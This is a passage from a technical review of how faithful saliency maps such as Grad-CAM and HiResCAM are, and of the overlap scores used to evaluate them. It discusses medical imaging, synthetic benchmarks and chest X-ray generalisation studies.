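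### When finding part of a lesion is enough

A map that lies entirely inside a lesion and covers half of it has an IoU of 0.5. A map that covers the whole lesion and an equal area of healthy tissue has the same IoU, but its precision is 0.5, while the first map's is 1. The first map may be a good explanation, because a classifier often needs only part of a lesion to recognise it. A segmentation network must outline the whole object, but it may still have identified the object from a few distinctive places.

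Researchers can learn more from precision and recall than from IoU alone, provided they calculate all three in the same way. *DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to detect pancreatic tumours and to produce attention maps that match human annotations. At τ = 0.5, it reports a precision of 100%, a recall of 63% and an IoU of 51%. If every highlighted pixel lies inside the annotation, IoU must equal recall, so the last two figures cannot have been calculated on the same regions. The paper's plot of IoU and F1 at thresholds from 0 to 0.9 is more useful, because it shows whether the ranking of methods changes with the threshold. Its method scored highest at most thresholds, but these scores mostly measure how well the training worked, because the network had learned to produce maps like the annotations.

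A score that requires only some overlap does not penalise partial coverage. In *ANATOMY OF A FAILURE*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise prostate cancer in two kinds of images of the same tissue. One kind showed the tissue stained with the usual pathology dyes, and the other recorded how it absorbed infrared light. The networks were 83.9% accurate on the stained images and 76.4% accurate on the infrared ones, even though the infrared data contain more chemical information.

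For each patch with a tumour, Oh and colleagues highlighted the top 1% to 10% of pixels in the Grad-CAM++ map. They scored each patch 1 at a given cut-off if any highlighted pixel lay in the tumour and 0 otherwise, then averaged over patches and cut-offs to get the concordance score. They rejected IoU and F1 because a network can recognise a patch as cancerous from part of the tumour. The infrared networks had lower concordance, so their highlights more often missed the tumour completely.

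The concordance score is so lenient that it needs a baseline map even more than IoU does. The top 1% of a 256 by 256 pixel patch is about 655 pixels. If these were scattered at random and the tumour covered 1% of the patch, they would all miss it only about 1 time in 700, so random noise would get an almost perfect concordance score. Grad-CAM++ maps are smooth, so their highlights cluster and can miss a tumour more easily, but a map with several scattered clusters still has an advantage over one with a single cluster. The hit rate is stricter because it uses only one pixel, and for a random map it equals the share of the image that the tumour covers.

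Oh and colleagues had evidence, better than the maps, that their infrared networks made little use of spatial detail. They retrained the networks on patches averaged to a single colour or infrared spectrum, which removed all spatial detail. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% on the stained images but changed by less than 0.5% on the infrared images.

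## Object photographs and synthetic images: overlap when the pixels used are known

When a map highlights areas outside the mask, the map may be wrong, or the network may have relied on something outside the mask. Telling which is true requires knowing what the network used. For a few kinds of network, researchers can work this out from how the network calculates its scores. For others, they can make images in which they control what predicts the label.

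### Grad-CAM's averaging step

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM can highlight places that a network did not use. Suppose a network recognises boats partly from blue in the lower half of a photograph, where water tends to be, and ignores blue in the upper half. The gradients for its "blue" feature map are positive in the lower cells and zero in the upper ones. Grad-CAM averages them into one positive weight for the whole feature map, so it highlights blue sky as well as water.

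HiResCAM leaves each gradient in its place and multiplies cell by cell:

$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiRes}}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

As with Grad-CAM, one then sets negative values to zero, scales the map and enlarges it. The brain-vessel study uses Seg-XRes-CAM without pooling, which applies the same formula to a segmentation network.

### The proof for one fully connected layer

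Draelos and Carin's proof is for networks whose last convolutional layer feeds straight into a single fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every feature map at every position, and the class score is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_p\sum_k w^c_{k,p}\,A^k_p$$

The gradient of the score with respect to A<sup>k</sup><sub>p</sub> is the weight w<sup>c</sup><sub>k,p</sub>. HiResCAM's value at cell p is therefore the sum of w<sup>c</sup><sub>k,p</sub>A<sup>k</sup><sub>p</sub> over all feature maps, which is exactly what that cell adds to the score. A positive value means that the cell raised the score, and the values of all cells plus the constant equal the score.

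Grad-CAM replaces each weight with the average for its feature map, so its values generally don't add up to the score. Before negative values are set to zero, HiResCAM gives 6 and 1 in the top row of the four-cell example and −8 and 0 in the bottom row. These add up to −1, which is the network's score if the constant is zero. Grad-CAM gives 2 and 0.5 in the top row and −2 and 1 in the bottom row, which add up to 1.5. It highlights the bottom right cell, although the weights there are zero, so that cell's features don't affect the score.

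Many standard networks average each feature map over all positions before the final layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. In these networks every position has the same weight, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. An ordinary DenseNet121 produced the best maps in the chest X-ray benchmark, so Draelos and Carin's criticism of Grad-CAM does not apply to those maps if they came from the last convolutional layer.

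### A faithful map with a lower IoU

To get maps that differ, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and added a convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer. They trained both networks on 7,087 photographs from an enlarged version of PASCAL VOC 2012, using only whole-image labels. The test set had 1,449 photographs with 2,148 object masks in 20 classes.

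They report the distance between each map and the locations that the network used. For HiResCAM it is zero in every class, but this is a consequence of the proof and not a separate measurement. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both with the ResNet. IoU with the objects put the methods in the opposite order:

| Network | Grad-CAM, mean IoU (%) | HiResCAM, mean IoU (%) |
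|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8 | 29.1 |

Draelos and Carin chose the best threshold for each method, class and network, so a poorly chosen threshold does not explain the result. Grad-CAM's lead on the DenseNet is tiny, and HiResCAM did better on nine of the 20 classes. On the ResNet, HiResCAM did better on only five, and the largest gap was for sofas, at 36.3% to 28.3%.

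People also preferred the less faithful maps. Draelos and Carin showed paid online workers an unlabelled Grad-CAM map and HiResCAM map for each of 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as the more focused map 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13% of the time.

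Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM gives too much weight to a few feature maps that happen to cover more of the object. Its errors can also make a network look worse than it is. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was using the right organ.

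### When IoU can judge a network

Draelos and Carin argue that IoU with an object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct, much as Jacovi and Goldberg object to human labels in tests of faithfulness. Nobody can draw the right mask by hand, they say, because anyone who knew which pixels the network used would not need an explanation. An object mask is a valid substitute only if the network always relies on the object, and people use explanations because they can't assume this.

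IoU can test the network once the map has been proven faithful. A high IoU then means that the network relies on the object, and a low IoU means that it relies on the background or on other objects. The low HiResCAM scores have been interpreted as a sign that both of the networks tested made some use of background.

A low IoU doesn't show that the network uses the background. Draelos and Carin themselves say that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts, and a faithful map of such a part has a low IoU even if the network uses no background. Coarse map cells also lower the score, which may be why bicycles, with their thin frames, got only 14% to 16%. Precision would be a better measure of background use.

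The first half of the argument is sound, and it applies to the brain-vessel study. Abuzeid and colleagues used low overlap between their maps and the true masks as evidence against their network, but they would first have needed independent evidence that the maps were faithful.

### Where the proof stops

Draelos and Carin say that their proof does not cover maps from earlier layers, or networks with several fully connected layers. It also does not cover encoder–decoder networks such as the U-Mamba, which have nonlinear layers between most of their feature maps and the output.

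Nonlinear layers matter because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 however large the feature gets. If the feature's value is 5, the gradient is zero and HiResCAM highlights nothing, even though removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0.

One could extend the proof to the last decoder layer of many segmentation networks, but a map from that layer would only repeat the scores used to make the prediction. The proof does not extend to earlier layers, where a map could show something the prediction does not.

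Even where the proof holds, it applies to cells of a feature map, not to pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in a deep network, a cell can draw on a much larger area of the image than the patch beneath it. *FAME* (2026) found that in deeper face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the map drew on information from the centre of the face. The problem may be smaller in segmentation because, as the textbook notes, training with a label for every pixel makes each cell represent mostly its own surroundings.

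Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that shows both problems. They modified a VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 rows of cells, and permanently set all weights from the bottom nine rows to the next layer to zero. The network's five best guesses still included the right class for 87.0% of ImageNet images (top-5 accuracy).

The nine disconnected rows of cells cover the bottom 144 of the image's 224 pixel rows. But only the bottom 54 pixel rows had no influence on the output, because cells in the top five rows draw on pixels well below them. In this network, a map that shows exactly which cells are connected could therefore leave dark 90 pixel rows that can affect the prediction.

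Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. Grad-CAM and its relatives often highlighted the invisible object because they apply a single weight to each whole feature map. Five of the six methods in the building study share this flaw. The sixth, HiResCAM, does not, and it would give the disconnected cells a value of exactly zero because their gradients are zero.

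They also proved a result about Grad-CAM for a simpler network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\sigma^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here V is the number of filters, h × w the size of the feature maps, h′ × w′ their size after pooling, σ the standard deviation of the random weights and m the image patch that feeds the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the image that the network ignores. With random weights, the value before ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and removing the negative values always leaves a positive average, so this result is weaker evidence than the experiment with the trained network.

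### Rules built into the images

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled what the network had to learn. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are 12 possible combinations of objects. The researchers trained a separate network for each of seven rules for labelling the images.

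Two of the rules are simple and depend on one object, such as "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0". The other five depend on several objects. In one of them, the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 if only the large box is. If the large box is missing, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for the letter B.

Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every combination to see whether adding or removing one object changed the answer as the rule required. Accuracy was 100% for every combination under the simple rules and at least 90% under the complex ones. These results let them say which objects a correct map should highlight in each image.

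Their main score is the share of the map's total value that falls on the relevant objects, the same threshold-free score that Chen and colleagues used. They prefer it to IoU because an area-matched threshold can hide a second highlight. In their example, every pixel of the relevant object has a value of 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object has 0.8. Keeping only the highest-valued pixels, as many as the relevant object contains, gives an IoU of 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one. The shares are 0.75 and 0.24, which shows that the map also highlights the irrelevant object.

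Under the simple rules, most of the ten methods put more than half of the map's value on the right object. This share fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same. Under the complex rules, most averages were below one half. Only a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation averaged above one half for every combination tested under a complex rule, and only for one of the five complex rules. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under all seven rules, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

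The results were similar with larger networks and worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. A method that works on simple images may therefore not work on medical scans.

Some of the failures may be partly due to the reference. Under the rule described above, 13 of 15 method variants did worst on images with the large box and the letter B. Kim and colleagues count only the large box as relevant in these images, but the answer is 0 because the small box is missing, and a missing box has no pixels to highlight. The accuracy test also shows only that the letter does not change the label. The letter may still change the score, which the explanation methods try to explain.

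### Removing one part at a time

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this difficulty by measuring the score. They use silhouettes of computer-drawn birds from an earlier dataset called FunnyBirds, in which each bird consists of a beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. The importance of a part is the fall in the network's score when that part disappears:

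$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

In this formula, x is the image and S<sub>j</sub> contains the pixels of part j. Because the training images already include birds with missing parts, removing a part does not cause the distribution shift that blanking out part of a photograph can. The network also does not need to be accurate, because the reference describes what affects the network's score, not what should affect it.

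None of the six methods tested on images came close to the reference. On a similarity score that is 1 when two maps distribute importance identically, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient scored highest, at 0.38, and LIME lowest, at 0.29. On a second score, which measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from random ones, LIME was best at 0.93, while the plain gradient was at chance level, 0.50. The likely reason is that LIME first divides the image into segments that follow the bird's outline, so it finds the bird but not the parts of it that matter. LIME would therefore have scored well on overlap with a mask of the whole bird.

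Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that the network uses. If a network can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing only one of them changes its output little, so both parts appear unimportant in the reference.

### Pixels that carry no information about the class

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes (filled and empty versions of each shape) had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help predict the class. The networks were about 99% accurate on new backgrounds. The researchers concluded that any highlight on the background is an error and used the shape's mask as the correct explanation.

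That is a reasonable approximation, but high accuracy does not show that a network uses the whole shape or that it ignores the background. It might recognise a triangle by one corner, and it needs some contrast with the background to find the edge of an empty circle. A faithful map could therefore differ from the mask even in this controlled setting.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied the difference between an informative feature and a conspicuous one. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The table gives the AUROC of each network:

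| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks equally common | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network learned a spurious correlation, because its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. If attention maps show what a network has learned, its maps should highlight the watermark much more than the second network's do.

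The watermark's importance barely depended on whether it had predicted the class in training. For all three networks, pixels in the watermarked area had about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. With five explanation methods, the watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its importance. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two networks, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use any network, also gave the watermark extra importance.

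They then reversed how the computer stores brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed practically the same. But two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. These methods seem to respond largely to the size of the stored numbers.

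The experiment does not prove that the maps were unfaithful. A network that often sees uninformative watermarks may learn to subtract them from the fur underneath, in which case it does use those pixels. The third network was also somewhat less accurate on watermarked pictures, so the watermark affected it too. However, the maps failed to distinguish a harmful shortcut from a harmless nuisance, which is what Abuzeid and colleagues used theirs to do. HiResCAM and Seg-XRes-CAM were not among the five methods tested, so it is unknown whether either would do better.

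In overlap tests, a map can highlight an object because it stands out, whatever the network has learned. Arteries full of contrast dye are bright, and the TopCoW scans were noisier than the RSNA scans. A map that mainly followed bright structures could lose its overlap with the arteries on TopCoW because of the noise alone. An edge filter or the raw image, thresholded in the same way, would give a baseline map that takes little computation on both datasets.

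### Whether only a proof will do

Draelos and Carin say that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful to a type of network. The SMERF results partly support this claim, because methods that did well on simple rules did badly on complex ones. The user of a real network does not know how complex its rule is, so success in a few constructed cases is weak evidence that a method will be faithful to that network.

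Tests that alter the image can also mislead. Domeniconi and colleagues made a meaningless map that was 0.5 everywhere except one pixel at 0 and one at 1. A popular test multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. The meaningless map, which only dims the picture, scored about as well on this test as real explanations. It scored low on another test, which replaces the most and least important pixels in turn and compares the effects. On the images of shapes, this second test also agreed better than the first with the known answer.

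Still, a single clear failure in a test can refute a claim of faithfulness, as it did for Grad-CAM on the network with the invisible area. A test can also answer a narrower question than a proof does, which is whether the network used certain pixels in a given image. If changing those pixels changes the output, the network used them, and this requires no theorem about the explanation method. The main uncertainty is what to replace the pixels with, so it helps to train the network on images with missing parts.

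Even a proof depends on how "used" is defined. Draelos and Carin define it as what each cell adds to the score, compared with a cell whose features are all zero. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't identify which pixels produced the features. They are right that only a proof can give a guarantee for every image. No such proof is available for a segmentation network, so changing the input provides the best available evidence.

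### Moving the map while keeping the accuracy

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how much a map can change while accuracy stays the same. They trained a DenseNet-121 on the CheXpert chest X-rays and then fine-tuned it on images with radiologists' masks. The quantity to minimise was the usual classification error plus a penalty:

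$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{x}\lVert E(x)-M(x)\rVert^2$$

E(x) is the attention map scaled to between 0 and 1, M(x) is the true mask, and α sets the weight of the penalty. To push the map away from the finding, they replaced M(x) with its inverse, 1 − M(x). They then measured AUROC and the pointing-game hit rate of Grad-CAM on other images:

| Finding | Fine-tuning | AUROC | Hit rate |
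|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Towards the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Away from the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Towards the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Away from the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The explanation method was the same in every row, so the differences come from the network. Baniecki and colleagues therefore object to the chest X-ray benchmark's conclusion that explanation methods locate findings poorly. In their view, overlap with a true mask measures the network and the explanation method together, so a low score may come from the network.

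What changed inside the network is less clear. If this DenseNet has the standard final layers, Grad-CAM shows exactly how much each cell adds to the score, so the fine-tuning did move the evidence to other cells. But those cells can depend on distant pixels, so the network tuned away from the mask might still recognise a partly collapsed lung by its appearance and pass the result to cells elsewhere. Covering the lung in the image would show whether it does.

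The maps were harder to move in most other cases. Baniecki and colleagues also tested three network designs with four explanation methods, and measured the share of top-ranked pixels that lay in the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contained. The largest difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning was 0.243, for a Swin transformer with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The two versions of that model had almost identical AUROCs, 0.724 and 0.723. For most other combinations, the difference was below 0.1, and in some of them the two versions also differed in accuracy.

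### Different methods on the same image

Even with the network and the image fixed, the overlap depends on the explanation method. Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, applied nine methods to one ResNet-50 classifier. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME often had an IoU with each other of less than 0.4. The methods' mean IoU with the true masks also varied between datasets, as five of them show:

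| Method | Birds | PASCAL VOC | Underwater scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output, ranks last of these five on PASCAL VOC and second on the underwater scenes. From PASCAL VOC to the underwater scenes, overlap falls by 0.15 with Grad-CAM but rises by 0.22 with occlusion. Someone using the change in overlap to judge how well the network handles new data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network, depending on the method.

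The absolute values need some caution because Grad-CAM's IoU of 0.70 on PASCAL VOC is more than twice what Draelos and Carin found on the same dataset, even though they chose thresholds to maximise the score. Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM covered only 50% to 60% of the objects there, and IoU cannot exceed that share if both refer to the same regions. They measured coverage against masks from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation network, which may explain some of the discrepancy but probably not all.

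They treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that a highlight is correct. This is sensible, since several methods could all wrongly highlight the same bright edge. Disagreement does not prove an error either. Grad-CAM shows which cells of the last layer add to the score, while LIME estimates how removing parts of the image changes the score, and both can be right. The regions may also differ in size, which limits their maximum IoU.

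## Chest X-rays from different sites and views: overlap and accuracy on shifted data

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests, mostly on chest X-rays, whether training that makes a network more accurate on new data also raises the overlap between its attention maps and expert masks. It usually should if low overlap is a sign that the network has learned the wrong features. The researchers initially believed that attention maps can diagnose poor generalisation, but came to doubt it.

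### Shortcuts that reverse at test time

They built three tasks in which a shortcut predicts the correct label during training and the wrong label afterwards. The simplest uses computer-drawn images with one or two crosses in random positions, and the network has to tell how many there are. Every training image with two crosses also has a small box in the bottom right corner, and every training image with one cross has it in the bottom left. The validation and test images swap the corners, so a network that relies on the box has an AUROC of 0.

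In the site task, the network has to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. During training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart come from PadChest and 10% from NIH. The test set reverses these shares. In the view task, the network has to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut is the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front. One view supplies 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other supplies 90% in testing. Viviano and colleagues also made versions of both tasks in which the diagnosis is not linked to the site or view.

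The masks differ in quality. The crosses have exact masks and the pneumonia images have boxes around the affected areas. For the enlarged hearts, the researchers used a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, because images from the two sites differed far from the lungs. High overlap in this task therefore means only that the map avoids the edges, and a map centred on the wrong organ could also have high overlap.

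### Using masks in training

Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with five methods that use the masks. Two of these, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) and GradMask, penalise the network when pixels outside the mask could affect its output. GradMask minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\odot(1-M)\Big\rVert_2$$

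Here L<sub>class</sub> is the usual classification error, ŷ<sub>0</sub> and ŷ<sub>1</sub> are the scores of the two classes, M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. RRR works similarly but uses the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the difference in scores.

The other three methods use a copy of the image, x<sub>M</sub>, in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order. Shuffling destroys any shapes there but keeps the same mix of brightness values. ActDiff penalises the difference between the features o that the network computes for the two versions:

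$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_M)-o(x)\rVert_2$$

The adversarial method trains a second network to predict which version of the image produced the first network's features, and trains the first network to make those predictions wrong. The last method trains on shuffled copies and tests on whole images.

The researchers trained each method from ten random starting points and made three kinds of map. The input gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Integrated gradients add up these effects along a path from a black image to the real one. For the third kind, occlusion, they divided the image into a 15 by 15 grid. To compute the IoU, they highlighted as many pixels in each map as the mask contained.

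### Accuracy and overlap

On the crosses, networks trained the ordinary way learned the shortcut and had an AUROC of 0. All five mask methods did better, although training with GradMask and RRR was unstable. Networks with higher AUROCs generally had higher IoUs. The one exception was the networks trained on shuffled images, which generalised well even though their maps still highlighted the box. These networks could not have learned that the box predicted the label.

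The link was much weaker on X-rays. These are the average test results for the site task:

| Training | AUROC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
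| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

And for the view task:

| Training | AUROC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

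In the site task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both overlap and accuracy, but the most accurate networks, those trained on shuffled images, had ordinary overlaps. In the view task, ActDiff had the highest AUROC, but its overlap was lower than with ordinary training for all three kinds of map. The paper's text mentions a slight rise in overlap, which the table contradicts. GradMask had the best overlap but recognised pneumonia no better than chance.

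Ranking the six kinds of training by these averages gives correlations between AUROC and IoU of 0.41, 0.67 and −0.09 (in column order) for the site task, and −0.49, −0.31 and −0.83 for the view task. Six points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the network with the best overlap in the view task had a poor AUROC.

Many of the overlaps may also be close to chance. If the circle covers half the image, a random map that covers the same amount has an IoU of about 0.33, which is what ordinary training got with integrated gradients. If the pneumonia boxes cover a tenth of the image, the chance IoU is about 0.05.

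One comparison in the same tables gives overlap scores more support. When the training data had no shortcut, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the site task and 0.76 in the view task, and the IoU was higher for every kind of map than when the data had the shortcut. With integrated gradients, the IoU was 0.42 rather than 0.33 for site and 0.10 rather than 0.05 for view. The test images also differed, which may explain some of the difference, but the maps probably did respond to the shortcut. However, the overlap did not reliably recover when a training method restored the accuracy.

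### How much the masks contributed

The accuracy gains in the view task depend on the choice of validation images. Viviano and colleagues used these images to choose the training settings and when to stop training, and in the main experiment the images had the same reversed shortcut as the test images. They also tried validation images with the same shortcut as the training set, which is closer to the situation of a developer with data from only one hospital. ActDiff's AUROC in the view task then fell from 0.68 to 0.33, although λ changed only from 1.6 to 1 and the learning rate stayed the same. Ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.37. In the site task, training on shuffled images and GradMask still did better than ordinary training, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.74 against 0.64.

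Another result in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the idea that ActDiff's penalty was responsible for its performance. When the researchers allowed much smaller values of λ, the search selected about 10<sup>−12</sup> for the view task, and the AUROC was 0.71. A penalty with that weight should contribute almost nothing to training, though the researchers suggest that even a tiny penalty can have a strong effect when the masks are small. The choice of stopping point and a learning rate almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training are more likely explanations. Just passing the shuffled copies through the network may also have changed how it normalises its features.

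RRR did not get a fair test in the tasks with a reversed shortcut either, because the search selected the lowest λ in its range, 0.0001, in both X-ray tasks. These problems weaken the case for training with masks. If accuracy can change this much with the learning rate or stopping point, there is also even less reason to expect the overlap score to follow it.

### Causes of failure without a location

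Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location in the image. The box in the synthetic images does, and it never overlaps the crosses. But the direction of the beam changes the whole X-ray, including the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades. A network could identify the view from the lungs themselves, and no mask would separate that shortcut from the signs of pneumonia.

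A network can start missing a disease while its attention map stays the same. Suppose two cells of a Grad-CAM map add 3 and 1 to the score for a disease, and the network predicts the disease when the score is above 3. If lower contrast in images from a new scanner halves both contributions, the score falls from 4 to 2 and the network misses the disease. The map has values of 1 and 0.33 in both cases after it is scaled to a peak of 1, so its overlap with any mask is unchanged.

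In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, the share of cases with fluid in the lung tissue that their DenseNet detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Its AUROC for this finding was still 0.83, so it ranked the patients reasonably well, but almost all the scores were below the cut-off. The remedy is to choose a new cut-off, which an attention map would not have shown.

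A shortcut can also lie inside the right organ. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a DenseNet whose maps concentrated on the upper right lung when detecting a collapsed lung. Such cases tended to appear there in its training data, CheXpert, but the network did worse on X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. A ResNet with more spread-out maps transferred better. The DenseNet's map may well have revealed the problem, but a high overlap with a lung mask would have hidden it. This explanation is based on comparing two networks, and covering the upper right lung in the X-rays would test it better.

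Other signals are spread too widely across the image for any single region to contain them. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks on whole PadChest X-rays and then blanked out parts of the test images. For all five findings, the networks did better with the lungs blanked out than with only the lungs visible. Networks trained and tested on images with a whole box around the lungs blanked out still had AUROCs of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view scored between 0.60 and 0.77, and did worse than the networks on every finding.

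Not all of that information is a shortcut. Fluid around the lungs, for example, may remain visible when a precise lung mask removes only the lungs. The attention map of a network that correctly uses this fluid would overlap little with the lung mask. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports signs of widely spread shortcuts in CheXpert, but cautions that real evidence of fluid also varies in position, which could produce the same pattern.

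A map may miss a shortcut even when the shortcut occupies a known area, as with the background blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted. Maps could also highlight the visible hospital tag in the same study when the network did not rely on it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between input-gradient maps and the tag's mask was 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for networks that did not. Similarly, some networks highlighted the box without having learned to rely on it.

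### The right organ, read wrongly

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can be used to detect individual errors. A false positive has no lesion to outline, so they compared each map with the whole chest. They divided the share of the map's total value inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. A uniform map scores 1.

The DenseNet's median scores were between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for correct and wrong findings alike. The researchers explain that a confident false positive also comes from strong evidence, and that this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a real finding. They then measured how well each score separated correct from wrong positive findings, where 0.5 is chance:

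| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Distance from the decision cut-off | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The map was informative only in Hanoi, and even there it was less informative than the distance from the cut-off, which can be calculated without a map. In the NIH data, maps that were more concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after the researchers accounted for confidence, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. A warning system tuned on the NIH data therefore weighted the map in the wrong direction for Hanoi, and adding the map to the distance lowered the system's score there by 0.023.

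Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of findings at each hospital, because for each finding taken separately, the map was close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi. This explanation is little help to a hospital, which would not know in advance what mix of errors to expect. The test is also quite coarse, since a map can lie in the chest and still miss the diseased part.

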